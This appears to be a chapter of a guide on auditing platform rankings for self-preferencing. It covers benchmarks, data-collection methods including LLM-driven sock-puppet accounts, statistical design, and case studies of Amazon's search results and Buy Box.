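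The Spotify test assumes that a neutral platform wants as many plays as possible. A shop may reasonably care about prices as well. Reimers and Waldfogel allow for this by assuming that the platform gives each product a score:

score = *κ*₁ × ln(price) + *κ*₂ × appeal + *ψ* × own

Appeal is how attractive buyers find a product at its price, regardless of its position in the list. The term *ψ* is measured in units of the score, so favouritism makes it positive. Ranking by appeal alone serves buyers best, and weighting price and appeal equally maximises sellers' revenue. Any mix of the two counts as neutral, and a *ψ* other than zero counts as bias. A platform can therefore rank by its own income and still count as neutral if it earns the same percentage on everything, but not if it earns a higher percentage on its own goods.

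To run the outcome-based test, the auditor regresses the logarithm of sales on position, price and ownership. If the coefficient on ownership is negative, the company's products sell less than rivals' at the same position and price, which indicates favouritism. In the simulated markets, the test gave the right answer in 96 percent of cases with the logarithm of sales and in 98 percent with plain sales figures. The errors were failures to detect small biases. The method assumes that a better position increases sales by the same proportion for the company's products as for rivals'.

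On real data, the two methods often disagreed about the size of the bias. Both found that the travel site Expedia ranked chain hotels slightly too low in 2013, by about 0.6 places when the comparison used features and 1.8 when it used bookings. Both found that Amazon favoured its own titles in a daily list of about 50 discounted e-books, but one put the advantage at 5 places and the other at 43.

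The same method can give different answers depending on how the auditor converts a gap in sales into a number of places. A song in fifth place gets fewer streams than one in fourth partly because it is less appealing and partly because fewer people notice it. On Spotify, each reason accounts for about half the difference. Only the part due to appeal shows how much better a song must be to deserve to rank one place higher. Reimers and Waldfogel removed the other part and, with similar Spotify data, estimated the bias at 4.2 places instead of about two. To separate the two parts, an auditor needs data on the same item in different positions, or data from a platform that sometimes shuffles its results, as Expedia did in 121,545 of the searches.

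### Averages and marginal items

An outcome-based test can mislead when "the same position" covers items of very different quality. Suppose a shop gives a "recommended" badge to products above a cut-off. The table shows the percentage of visitors who buy each badged product in two invented shops.

| | Shop's own products | Average | Rivals' products | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral shop, cut-off of 10 for everyone | 10, 11, 12 | 11 | 10, 20, 30 | 20 |
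| Biased shop, cut-off of 6 for its own and 10 for rivals | 6, 8, 31 | 15 | 10, 15, 20 | 15 |

An auditor comparing average sales would accuse the neutral shop of bias and clear the biased one. The neutral shop's own products sell less on average only because none of them is outstanding, while the biased shop has one outstanding product that raises the average for its own products despite the weak ones. The auditor would reach the right answer in both cases by comparing the products that only just earned the badge. In the neutral shop, the weakest badged product sells to 10 percent of visitors, whether it is the shop's own or another seller's. In the biased shop, the shop's own weakest badged product sells to 6 percent of visitors, and the weakest from other sellers sells to 10 percent.

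An outsider does not know the cut-off for a badge, but can look for products that gain and lose the badge from week to week, since these are probably close to it. One weak product with a badge may be due to chance, so the comparison needs many products. Exact ranks are better than badges or "first page" because each rank covers a narrower range of quality, although a product can still take first place by a narrow or a wide margin.

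Aguiar and colleagues also compared neighbouring ranks. If an independent song in second place attracts fewer streams than a major-label song in third, swapping them would probably increase the total, because the major-label song did better with less exposure. A curator who keeps the original order acts as if a stream of an independent song were worth more. By the study's estimate, Spotify's curators ranked songs as if it were worth 40 to 45 percent more. These figures still use the average streams at each rank, which only partly solves the problem.

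### Letting ownership count only through a prediction

Haupt's definition of neutral treatment allows a platform to take ownership into account, but only in predicting how customers will respond. If customers prefer the platform's own product because it arrives on time, the product may rank higher. If two offers have the same predicted response and face the same competitors, ownership must make no difference:

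P(rank | prediction, own) = P(rank | prediction, rival)

The predictions must also be calibrated, meaning that on average they match what would happen if the platform put the offer in a given position. An algorithm trained only on past sales might not meet this condition, because past sales partly reflect past positions. Features that closely track ownership, such as shipping by the platform, may be used in the prediction but must not affect the ranking in any other way.

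The paper illustrates the definition with a featured offer, a prominent slot that holds one offer at a time. Among offers with similar features, 12 percent of visitors click on the platform's own when it is featured and 10 percent click on a rival's. This difference alone does not establish self-preferencing, since customers may like the platform's offers for reasons missing from the list of features. To test this, the platform takes offers with identical predictions and chooses at random which to feature. If the same share of visitors now click on its own offers as on rivals' offers, and featuring an offer raises clicks for both groups, the predictions account for the original difference. Haupt concludes that such a platform is not self-preferencing.

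The experiment shows that the predictions are accurate, not that the platform follows them, so one more check is necessary. Suppose the platform predicts 11 percent for both its own offer and a rival's. Over many such ties, each side's offer should be featured about half the time. If the platform features its own in 80 percent of them, ownership is directly affecting the choice. Haupt's procedure for platforms should reveal this because it compares actual rankings with the declared rule. The paper also treats any remaining click advantage for the platform's offers as a sign of self-preferencing. That is doubtful, because the platform may have underrated an offer that beats its prediction.

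Only the platform holds the data for these checks. The auditor would need a log of every offer considered for each search, with its owner, the predictions and features used at that moment, and what the customer did next. The platform would also have to randomise the ranking for a small share of its traffic. Haupt suggests 0.01 percent, or 10,000 searches a day on a site with 100 million daily searches. The Digital Markets Act does not prescribe such an experiment, but Article 8 requires gatekeepers to "ensure and demonstrate compliance", which puts the burden of producing evidence on them.

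Even with full access, an audit's result depends on which customer response the platform predicts. Haupt accepts clicks or purchases, but customers may click on something they later regret. Past favouritism can also give customers a real reason to prefer a product, because one that spent five years at the top of the page will have collected more reviews than its rivals.

### When favouring one's own products helps buyers

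Some economists object that self-preferencing can be good for buyers, for instance when the platform's product is cheaper or more reliable. *Does it Matter if Competition is Fair or on the Merits?* argues that the practice can strengthen or weaken competition, and that common standards of fairness do not reliably predict which. On this view, authorities should examine the effects case by case.

A French case suggests that a remedy can do harm. In 2021 France's competition authority concluded that Google had used its dominant software for managing publishers' advertising space to favour its own tool for selling that space. Google promised to share auction data equally with rival tools. In *Gatekeepers and Self-Preferencing*, Decarolis and Li compared large French sites with a statistically constructed control group and found that publishers' revenue and the number of advertisers fell markedly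 after the change took effect in June 2022. The remedy had encouraged publishers to switch to rival technology, and Decarolis and Li estimate that advertisers got about ten times as much value from publishers using Google's. Their model also predicts severe long-run harm to both publishers and advertisers if the dominant company takes over the whole market for the connected service. The case concerns connected services, not the ranking of products, so it is weak evidence about a shop's search page.

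For rankings, Haupt's definition resolves much of the objection. A lower price or better reliability makes customers more likely to buy, which raises the prediction and therefore the rank. Only a lift beyond what customers' own choices justify counts as self-preferencing. A platform could still argue that this bias should be permitted because it needs the extra lift to recover the cost of developing good products, but the ranking would still be biased.

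Estimating how much the bias hurts buyers and sales can help to settle that argument. For the discounted e-books, Reimers and Waldfogel calculate that Amazon's ranking reduced the benefit to buyers by 3.3 percent and sales revenue by 5.3 percent compared with the same ranking without favouritism, though they describe the figures as illustrative. They also point out that competition limits how much a shop can promote its own brands. A large platform with few competitors is less likely to lose customers who are annoyed by such promotion.

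Article 6(5) contains no exception for self-preferencing that benefits buyers. By contrast, Article 6(4), on installing other companies' apps, expressly allows necessary and proportionate security measures. A gatekeeper with a better product could still argue that the rival's product is not "similar", so the dispute would again be about which benchmark to use.

### Choosing a benchmark

The data an auditor can get largely determine which benchmark is practical.

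| Data available | Neutral treatment means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Saved pages | Rivals can use the same formats, labels and filters | Leaves open who deserves the top place |
| Positions and features | Items with the same features rank alike | Unseen quality, and features that stand in for ownership |
| Positions and sales, clicks or plays | The company's items do as well as rivals' in the same position | Unequal promotion, and averages that hide marginal items |
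| The same, with some positions randomised | As above, with the bias measurable in places | A position may help the company's items more than others, or less |
| The platform's logs, predictions and experiments | Ownership affects rank only through the prediction | Clicks and purchases may not reflect what serves users |

Most outsiders can see positions and features. Adding even a rough measure of sales is often worth the effort, because the outcome-based test does not require the auditor to know everything buyers care about. Sellers may share their own figures, and some platforms publish play counts or bestseller ranks.

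An audit can rely on rough figures only if they are equally rough for the company's own products and everyone else's. Reimers and Waldfogel had to use Amazon e-book sales that a data company had inferred from bestseller ranks. These figures may not properly separate sales from loans through Amazon's subscription service, which includes nearly all the titles Amazon publishes but only some of the others. Part of the apparent favouritism could therefore come from how the data company counted sales. An auditor can repeat the comparison using only titles in the subscription service, whoever published them.

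## Collecting evidence from outside and measuring it

An auditor with a testable claim and a benchmark still needs data, which the company will seldom provide. A few searches by hand are occasionally enough. In 2010 Edelman found that Google's own health service always came first in searches for health-related keywords. Sandvig and colleagues report that Google stopped placing it first after the finding received publicity. But many systems personalise their output, so one person's searches cannot show how they treat everyone else.

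Sandvig and colleagues proposed more systematic methods, and later work has extended their classification. Harpenau and colleagues report that Bandy's 2021 review, *Problematic Machine Behavior*, found scraping to be the most common method, followed by crowdsourcing and sock-puppet accounts. Harpenau and colleagues' own framework, from December 2025, adds user surveys and audits that the platform supports.

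### Scraping and official data interfaces

A scraper is a program that opens web pages as a visitor would, saves them and extracts chosen details. To study a shop's search page, the auditor lists search terms and has the program enter each one at set times. For every product on the page, the program records the position, price, rating, seller and any "sponsored" label. This produces a large sample of what the shop shows an anonymous visitor, but it doesn't reveal what a customer with ten years of purchases would see or what anybody bought. Each site needs its own scraper, which may stop working when the site changes. Many sites block scrapers or forbid them in their terms of service.

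The choice of search terms limits what the auditor can conclude. According to Harpenau and colleagues, some studies of self-preferencing searched for the most popular products, some for a mix of popular and obscure ones, and some for products in categories where the platform sells many of its own. The last approach gives the best chance of finding bias, but the result may not hold for the rest of the platform.

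Some companies offer an official data interface (API). The auditor's program sends it a search term and receives the results as structured data. This takes less work than scraping and avoids some of the legal risk, but the company decides what data the API provides. Its results can also differ from those on the ordinary search page. For this reason, *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), a study of Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, collected everything from the page itself. An auditor who uses an API should load a random sample of the same searches in a browser and compare the results.

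Neither method usually gives sales figures, which an outcome-based test requires. Auditors of Amazon have sometimes obtained these figures from businesses that trade there. Harpenau and colleagues mention that Hartzell and Haupt used the records of a high-volume seller, and that Lee and Musolff used data from a company that adjusts sellers' prices for them.

### Sock-puppet accounts

To find out how a system treats different kinds of user, an auditor can create sock-puppet accounts, give each one a profile and a history, and record what the system shows it. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 such accounts. In the basic procedure, an account searched for videos on an assigned topic, such as vaccination, and watched 25 that matched its assigned opinion. It played each one to the end, liked it and bookmarked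 it. After waiting a day, it scrolled through TikTok's recommended videos for up to an hour a day, responding in the same way to matching videos and skipping most others after a second or two.

An auditor who creates accounts knows everything they have done. If two groups of accounts have the same history and differ only in their stated age, a consistent difference in what the platform shows them probably comes from age. But the accounts are new, and they imitate a real person less convincingly the longer they interact with the platform. They can also be expensive to create if the platform asks for a telephone number.

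Studying real users first can help auditors imitate them better. In *Empire Amplifier*, Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) tested whether YouTube steers children in Kyrgyzstan from Kyrgyz-language videos towards Russian ones. Members of the team had earlier observed how children there find videos, so the experiments covered both searching and browsing. To signal an interest in Kyrgyz, the researchers played a series of Kyrgyz cartoons on an account.

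### Data donation and browser extensions

Real users can also supply the data. In a data donation, volunteers hand over records of what a system showed them, often through a browser extension that copies pages as they browse. These records reflect users' real histories, but it is hard to identify causes from them. If older volunteers see more of a shop's own brands than younger ones do, the reason could be their age, their past purchases, their devices or something the auditor never recorded. People willing to share their shopping data may also differ from typical customers.

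A browser extension can change pages as well as record them. Harpenau and colleagues describe how Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay used one to hide Amazon's own brands from some shoppers. For a second group, it hid the same number of randomly chosen products, because hiding any product might change how people shop. A third group saw the normal pages.

Sock puppets give the auditor more control, but donated data are more realistic. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* combined the two. People recruited online received $2 each to let their browsers run 80 searches through the researchers' server. For each one, the server simultaneously sent the same search from two fresh accounts. The fresh accounts should have received identical results, so any difference between them was noise. A larger difference between the participant's results and those of the fresh accounts pointed to personalisation.

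Even this design changed what it measured, because participants' searches had to use Google's unencrypted pages, which carried a notice that some kinds of personalisation were switched off. The researchers ran a separate seven-day test to see how much this mattered.

### Test accounts run by AI agents

A script that likes every video with a certain hashtag doesn't imitate a person well. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used a language model instead. They wrote 14 personas, descriptions of imaginary Americans based on census data and a survey of political attitudes, and gave each one to OpenAI's GPT-4o as a fixed instruction. For every post that X showed an account, the model chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it, and software carried out the choice in a browser.

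Morosini and colleagues planned 80 accounts for each persona, in four groups of 20. In one group, the profile matched the persona. In each of the others, they kept the instruction to the model the same but changed one thing that X could see or infer: the location of the internet connection, the date of birth, or the gender suggested by the display name. An account could behave like a woman in her twenties while its date of birth implied an age of 60. This separates X's response to who users appear to be from its response to what they do. Researchers can rarely do this with data from real users, because people's behaviour tends to vary with their age and background.

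Many accounts failed verification during setup, so 826 ran instead of the planned 1,120. They were active for 13 days on average, between 5 and 28 November 2024, just after the US presidential election. Each spent half its sessions in X's algorithmic For You feed and half in the Following feed, which shows posts by accounts the user follows, newest first. Their feeds showed more than 200,000 posts in total.

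| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Relative change in For You feed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39% | +14% to +70% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32% | +24% to +42% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23% | +16% to +32% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14% | +9% to +20% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6% | −15% to +2% |

The changes are relative, so toxic posts rose from 3.9 percent of the feed to about 5.4 percent. The increase was concentrated among left-leaning personas, whose For You feeds had 80 percent more toxic posts than their Following feeds. There was no clear change for right-leaning personas. Right-leaning posts increased by a similar proportion for both groups. Changing a persona's age, gender or location had little effect on average.

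These figures describe how the mix of posts changes when someone switches from one feed to the other. They do not measure whether X gains from the difference. They also do not isolate the effect of X's ranking, because the For You feed includes posts by people the user does not follow.

An obvious worry is that GPT-4o does not behave like the people it imitates. Morosini and colleagues answer that it doesn't have to when they compare accounts with the same persona. Suppose the model's odd habits add *b* to the share of toxic posts. The habits are the same in both groups, so *b* cancels out:

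(*y*₁ + *b*) − (*y*₀ + *b*) = *y*₁ − *y*₀

The accounts only have to behave consistently, and realistically enough for X to personalise their feeds. This is a good answer as long as *b* is the same in both groups. *b* would differ if, for example, X reacted differently to a habit of reading replies in a 25-year-old's account than in a 60-year-old's.

The answer works less well for the comparison of the two feeds. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that the model's habits may have influenced what X learned to recommend, and therefore the size of the changes in the table. The agents had unusual habits. They opened the replies to 57 percent of posts, liked 6 percent, and followed a new author only 13 times in 243,259 decisions. The changes could be larger or smaller for human readers, and volunteers could help to settle this by recording both of their own feeds.

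### Advertisers' tools and published code

Platforms let advertisers choose a target audience and tell them who saw each advertisement, and an auditor can use the same tools by becoming a paying customer. In a typical test, the auditor buys two advertisements that differ only in the photograph, gives them the same target audience, budget and running time, and compares the audiences in the platform's reports. A large difference suggests that the delivery algorithm treats the two photographs differently. Both advertisements should run at the same time because other advertisers' bids can distort the comparison.

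Even a few advertisements can produce a statistically significant result if enough people see them, but the finding may not apply to other advertisements. The reports also leave out some characteristics of the audience. Auditors often infer these from voter records, which introduces errors that make it harder to detect a real difference.

X has published the source code of its recommendation system, but Morosini and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot verify it without the trained model's weights, the data and the surrounding infrastructure. Code can reveal an explicit rule, such as an exemption for the company's own products, but seldom a learned preference. Harpenau and colleagues add that real systems are too complex for a reader to predict their output from the code. Published code is more useful for deciding what to test, for instance if outsiders find a feature in it that they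 did not know about.

### Measuring the noise floor

Two people who search for the same thing at the same moment may see different results for reasons unrelated to who they are. Search engines update their indexes constantly, data centres hold slightly different copies, results depend on location, and some users are in an A/B test. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* describes controls for these problems, and Hoang et al. (2015) adopted several of them in *Domain-specific queries and Web search personalization*.

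The basic control is a pair of accounts that differ in one feature. Both send the same queries at the same time, so they build up the same search history. They connect from the same block of internet addresses, which keeps their apparent location constant, and their queries go to the same server. The auditor then adds an exact copy of one account. The difference in results between the two identical accounts is the noise floor, and a difference between the paired accounts is meaningful only if it is clearly larger.

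Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a shop changes its search results for members of its paid delivery scheme (the figures are invented). Two identical non-member accounts share 9.2 of their top ten results on average. If a member and a non-member share 9.1, there is little sign that membership matters. If they share 7.5, it probably does. One pair of identical accounts is not enough, because the shop may have put them in different versions of an A/B test. With ten such pairs, the auditor can also see how much the noise varies from pair to pair.

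The measure of similarity has to suit the claim. The Jaccard index is the number of results two lists share, divided by the number of different results in both lists together. Two lists of ten with eight results in common score 8/12, or 0.67. But if the shop moves its own charger from tenth place to first and leaves the other products in order, the lists still contain the same ten products and score a perfect 1. Kendall's tau would detect the move, because it compares the order of every pair of products:

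tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Ten products form 45 pairs. Moving the charger to the top reverses nine of them, so tau is (36 − 9)/45 = 0.6. A tau this low shows that the order has changed, but not who gained. To support a claim of deployer bias, the auditor should also compare the positions of the shop's own products directly.

An earlier search can affect the results of a later one. In one test, researchers searched Google from Boston for "hawaii" and then immediately for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain. The second set of results included the chain's shops in Hawaii. To measure this carry-over, they ran two browsers side by side. One searched for two terms in turn and the other searched only for the second. When the searches were less than ten minutes apart, the two browsers shared about seven of ten results for the second term. After ten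 minutes the effect disappeared, so the researchers waited 11 minutes between queries in the main experiments. They found no carry-over on Bing or DuckDuckGo. The 11-minute wait dates from 2012, so an auditor today should repeat the test on the system being audited.

Carry-over can last much longer in a social media feed. In the audit of X, each account used both feeds, so liking a post in one could have changed the other. Morosini and colleagues expected this to make the feeds more alike over time. The excess of right-leaning posts in the For You feed fell from 30 percent on the accounts' first day to 24 percent over the first week, and then barely changed. They attribute the early fall to X learning each account's interests. Carry-over that soon levelled off could also explain it, and the true difference between the feeds would then be larger than the one in the table.

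### How many accounts an audit needs

Suppose the shop's own product comes first in 50 percent of searches by non-members, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 55 percent among members. The usual standard is a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one, which is called 80 percent power. The number of independent observations per group is then

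*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to those two risks. With *p*₁ = 0.50 and *p*₂ = 0.55, this gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560.

An auditor might hope to get these from 78 accounts that make 20 searches each. But searches by the same account are not independent. If the shop has put an account in a test that favours its own products, most of that account's searches will be affected. With *m* searches per account and a correlation of *ρ* between the results of one account, the required number rises by a factor of

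1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*.

For 20 searches and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The auditor needs about 4,500 searches per group, or some 226 accounts. Making more searches with each account helps only a little:

| Searches per account | Searches per group | Accounts per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,560 | 1,560 |
| 5 | 2,180 | 437 |
| 20 | 4,520 | 226 |
| 100 | 17,000 | 170 |

With this correlation, the auditor needs at least 156 accounts per group, however many searches each account makes. The auditor can estimate the correlation from a small trial run. The size of the difference to be detected affects the number of accounts needed even more. Detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent takes only about 56 accounts per group if each account makes 20 searches.

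Pairing searches can considerably reduce the number needed. If a member and a non-member run the same search at the same moment, they will usually see the same product first. Suppose that in 7.5 percent of such pairs only the member sees the shop's own product first, and in 2.5 percent only the non-member does. The difference is still 5 percentage points, but about 310 independent pairs are enough to detect it, because differences between search terms no longer add noise. If the same accounts supply many pairs, the auditor must again allow for correlation.

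None of these calculations corrects for a narrow choice of search terms. If hundreds of accounts all search for the same 20 products, the results are precise but apply only to those 20 products.

### Testing many hypotheses at once

An auditor who checks enough product categories will eventually find one in which the shop's own products rank suspiciously high by chance. At the 5 percent level, 18 independent tests have about a 60 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.60).

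In their audit of X, Morosini and colleagues tested the average effect of three profile changes on six types of post, in 18 tests. Two results were significant at the 5 percent level. Accounts with an older stated age saw more toxic posts in the For You feed (*p* = 0.031), and accounts in more urban states saw fewer polarising ones (*p* = 0.024). The researchers then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and gives the *k*th a limit of 0.05 × *k*/18. A result counts as significant if its *p*-value, or any larger one, meets its limit. The two smallest *p*-values, 0.024 and 0.031, exceeded their limits of 0.0028 and 0.0056, and none of the larger ones met theirs, so neither result remained significant.

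Morosini and colleagues also tested each persona separately. Of the 252 tests, 26 were significant at the 5 percent level, while chance alone would produce about 13. A joint test for each type of post rejected the hypothesis that the profile changes affected no persona. X therefore probably responded to some of the changes, but the data do not reliably show which personas were affected. After the failed verifications, an average of only about 15 accounts remained for each combination of persona and profile. They call this part exploratory.

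The best protection against chance findings is to choose one main comparison before collecting data and to publish all the others, including those that showed no difference. In very large samples, even tiny differences become statistically significant, so an audit should also report how many ranking places or sales a difference amounts to.

### Errors in labelling

Many claims depend on labels, such as whether a post is toxic or a product belongs to the shop. Research assistants in Bishkek labelled the language of all 10,741 videos that Escher and colleagues collected. Pecher and colleagues came across more than 80,000 videos, too many to label by hand, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to label them.

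To check GPT-4.1, the researchers labelled 350 videos themselves. The model identified the four polarising topics with 95 to 98 percent accuracy and the opinion expressed with 90 to 100 percent accuracy. Adding soundtrack transcripts had improved the opinion labels by 6 percentage points on average. But each opinion figure comes from just 50 videos, so a score of 45 out of 50 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 79 to 96 percent. The researchers also note that they found the test videos by searching and may have picked unusually clear ones.

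Even an accurate labeller can distort the results when the category is rare. Suppose 4 percent of posts in one feed and 6 percent in another are toxic, and the labeller is right about 95 percent of toxic posts and 95 percent of harmless ones. The measured shares are

0.04 × 0.95 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 8.6 percent

and, by the same calculation, 10.4 percent. More than half of the "toxic" posts in the first feed are harmless. A true increase of 50 percent also looks like one of only 21 percent.

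Labelling errors hide differences if they are equally common among the company's products and rivals' products. If they are more common in one group, they can create a false difference, as with rough sales figures. For example, a scraper that recognises the shop's main brand but misses a brand it owns under another name will count some of the shop's products as rivals'. The auditor should check a random sample of labels by hand, separately for the company's products and for rivals'. Where a label calls for judgement, such as whether two products are comparable, the people who assign it should not know which product is the company's.

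Pecher and colleagues used the same model to control the accounts and to label the results. If the model misinterpreted a video, the error could affect both the signals TikTok received about an account and how the study counted the video. Using a second model for the labels would make it less likely that both steps contain the same mistake.

### Changes to the system and records for others

A company may update its algorithm during an audit without announcing it, and events can change what people post or buy. If the auditor tests non-members in September and members in January, any difference may come from changes during the months in between. The auditor should therefore test all groups at the same time. Keeping a few accounts unchanged throughout also helps. If their results suddenly shift, the system or its content has probably changed, and the auditor can analyse the periods before and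 after separately.

Most of Pecher and colleagues' accounts ran in September 2025, but the four that watched political videos from both sides ran in January 2026. TikTok showed those four accounts more left-leaning videos than right-leaning ones. The researchers warn that US events at the time may partly explain this, and that only an audit lasting months could identify a long-term tendency.

Companies seldom keep old rankings where outsiders can see them, so auditors usually cannot go back and collect a page they missed. They should save complete pages and screenshots as well as the extracted figures, since a later reader may need a detail that seemed unimportant. For each page, they should record the time, the location, and the account's settings and earlier actions. The archive should also include the scraper, the labelling instructions, the hand-checked labels and records of the accounts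 that failed or were blocked. Others can then check the analysis even if the system has changed. Pecher and colleagues have published their analysis code and offer anonymised data to researchers on request.

Audits that use AI agents also need to allow for a company changing or withdrawing a model that it runs on its own servers, such as GPT-4o, which controlled the accounts on X. Morosini and colleagues recorded the model's actions and written reasoning, so others can at least examine what it did. They produced most of the labels with gpt-oss-20b, a model with downloadable weights that others can run again on the same posts.

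A later team may also want to repeat the audit elsewhere. Escher and colleagues did so in Algeria, expecting that YouTube might favour French there as it had favoured Russian in Kyrgyzstan. YouTube mostly recommended recitations from the Quran, and the researchers could not interpret this without knowing what concerned people in Algeria.

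## Testing rankings in shops, search engines and travel sites

Several research teams and one newsroom have audited Amazon. Their results range from a large advantage for Amazon's own products to none. Much of the disagreement arises because the auditors differed on what counted as a search result and which reasons for a high rank were fair.

### First place in Amazon's search results

The Markup, a US news organisation that investigates technology companies, ran 11,342 popular search terms on Amazon's US site on 21 January 2021 without logging in. Its *How We Analyzed Amazon’s Treatment of Its “Brands” in Search Results* (2021) covers the 3,492 searches whose first page included a product from a brand that Amazon owns or sells exclusively. These products made up 5.8 percent of the listings but took first place in 19.5 percent of the searches. Competing brands made up 76.9 percent of the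 listings and took first place in 20.8 percent of the searches. Advertisements labelled "sponsored" came first in the remaining searches.

A few very good products could deserve many first places. The Markup therefore trained a model on 1,415 pairs, each containing the first and second unsponsored products on a page, to predict which one Amazon had put first. Using only whether each product belonged to an Amazon brand, the model was right 70.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Adding star ratings, numbers of reviews and other features raised this only to 73.2 percent. The model did not include price because package sizes varied too much. Amazon's brands are often cheap, so low prices may explain some of their first places.

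Amazon did not dispute the data in The Markup's *Amazon Puts Its Own Brands First Above Better-Rated Products* (2021), but a spokesperson said that the company does not favour its brands in search. She said that listings labelled "featured from our brands" were "merchandising placements", not search results. The Markup had counted them because they appeared in the grid marked as search results in the page's source code.

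This dispute greatly affects the result, because about 84 percent of the Amazon products in first place carried that label. Without them, Amazon's products came first in only about 3 percent of searches, which is less than their share of the listings. Other products would then move up, though, and some of those might also be Amazon's. The Markup's figures are therefore good evidence that Amazon gave its brands the best place on the page, but weak evidence that the algorithm ranking the other results favoured them. The difference hardly matters to a rival seller, but it may matter to shoppers if they notice and understand the label. In a survey of 1,000 US adults that The Markup commissioned, only 17 percent expected the first unsponsored result to be one of Amazon's brands.

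### Comparing similar products

*Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2023) used a browser extension to record 3,019 searches by 184 frequent Amazon shoppers in 2022, so the data include personalised results. Within the same search, Amazon's brands ranked 6.2 places higher than other products. After the researchers allowed for price, reviews, delivery, availability and how well the title matched the search, the advantage was 3.8 places, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.9 to 5.8.

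Sponsored products ranked 6.6 places higher than similar unsponsored ones, so Amazon's brands got more than half the boost that other sellers pay for. Brand recognition did not explain this boost, because 86 major brands such as Duracell and Pampers had no clear advantage. The researchers had no data on clicks or purchases, but Amazon does, and it may know that customers who see its brands buy them unusually often.

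In *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, Jürgensmeier and Skiera found almost the opposite in Europe. They measured how visible each product was in unsponsored results, using about a million anonymous searches a day in Germany, France and Britain. Amazon Basics products were 46 to 50 percent less visible than similar private-label products from other sellers. They also tested whether a product became more visible when Amazon was its default seller. They found an increase in only one of eight samples, 4.9 percent for French best-sellers, which may be due to chance.

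Both studies could be right. Farronato and colleagues compared products that appeared in the same search. A product that ranks well in a few searches but is missing from many others would do well in their test and badly in a measure of visibility across the whole site. The European study's test of default sellers also controlled for sales rank and Prime delivery. If past favouritism had raised Amazon's sales, controlling for sales rank would hide some of the favouritism.

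Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, tracked rankings over time in more than 8 million search results from 22 Amazon sites. Amazon's products ranked an average of 24 places better than others with similar basic characteristics. Soon after the EU designated Amazon a gatekeeper in September 2023, the advantage fell from 30 places to 20, while other major brands' positions did not change. Unmeasured differences in quality might explain a constant advantage, but not a sudden fall unless the products changed. The fall is the best outside evidence that Amazon controlled at least part of the advantage.

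It is less clear why the advantage fell. The rankings changed outside Europe as well, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in the same month. According to The Markup's *Amazon Ranks Its Own Products First, FTC Lawsuit Says* (2023), the agency alleged that Amazon's results favour its own products even when the company knows competing ones are better. Either event could have prompted a change, and so could a decision to stop selling some of Amazon's own products.

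### Recommendations on product pages

Amazon's product pages recommend other products too. Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *When the Umpire is also a Player*, collected these recommendations for 5,352 batteries and 10,775 backpacks on Amazon's Indian site. They compared the list of sponsored products with the list of products that customers had also viewed. They used the "also viewed" list as the neutral benchmark, assuming that it reflects what shoppers want to look at. The table shows how many product pages recommended the average product.

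| | "Also viewed" list | Sponsored list |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's batteries | 46 | 520 |
| Other batteries | 11 | 9 |
| Amazon's backpacks | 45 | 164 |
| Other backpacks | 34 | 52 |

Product quality does not easily explain the difference. The study's regression implies that Amazon's backpacks appeared in about 17 percent fewer "also viewed" lists than other brands' backpacks with the same ratings, number of reviews and type of seller, but in about twice as many sponsored lists.

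A list of advertisements isn't meant to be neutral, however, and any company that advertised heavily would do well in it. More than four fifths of the other brands' batteries received no sponsored recommendation. It matters more whether Amazon gets the space on the same terms as everyone else. Amazon told Congress that when it keeps space for its own brands, it gives up the fees that other advertisers would have paid. Outsiders can't see the bids, so they can't check whether Amazon's products would have won the space in a fair auction.

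Comparing against this benchmark may also understate Amazon's advantage, because advertisements lead people to view a product, and those views can then move it into the "also viewed" list.

### The default seller

Several sellers often offer the same product on Amazon. Amazon chooses one as the default and places its offer beside the "Buy Now" button, in a panel known as the Buy Box. About 80 percent of sales go through this panel. The Buy Box is easier to audit than a search page because the competing offers are for the same product and can differ only in price, delivery and seller.

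Raval (2022), in *Steering in One Click*, studied about 3.5 million offers for 833,667 products in the United States, Britain, Germany and France. He estimated how much weight Amazon's choices gave to price, stock, the seller's ratings and who sold and shipped the product. In his model, an offer loses 8.37 points for each unit increase in the logarithm of its price. An offer from an independent seller that uses Amazon's warehouses and delivery loses a further 1.24 points compared with Amazon's own offer, even if the seller has a million ratings and a perfect score. The equivalent price increase is

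exp(1.24 / 8.37) − 1 ≈ 0.16,

so Amazon treats this seller's offer as if it were 16 percent dearer. For an equally good seller that ships its own goods, the figure is 46 percent. If Amazon charges $25, the first seller must charge about $21.50 to have the same chance of becoming the default, and the second about $17.

The 46 percent partly reflects slower delivery, which the data did not include. The 16 percent is more informative, because Amazon ships both products. It is partly due to Amazon sometimes naming no default seller when only independent sellers have offers. Among products with a default seller, the 16 percent falls to 10 percent and the 46 percent to 31 percent.

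Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, told Congress that the Buy Box favours products that qualify for Prime delivery because it is designed to pick the offer customers would like most. This could justify much of the penalty for sellers that ship their own goods, but it does not explain why Amazon's offer beats one from a seller that also offers Prime delivery.

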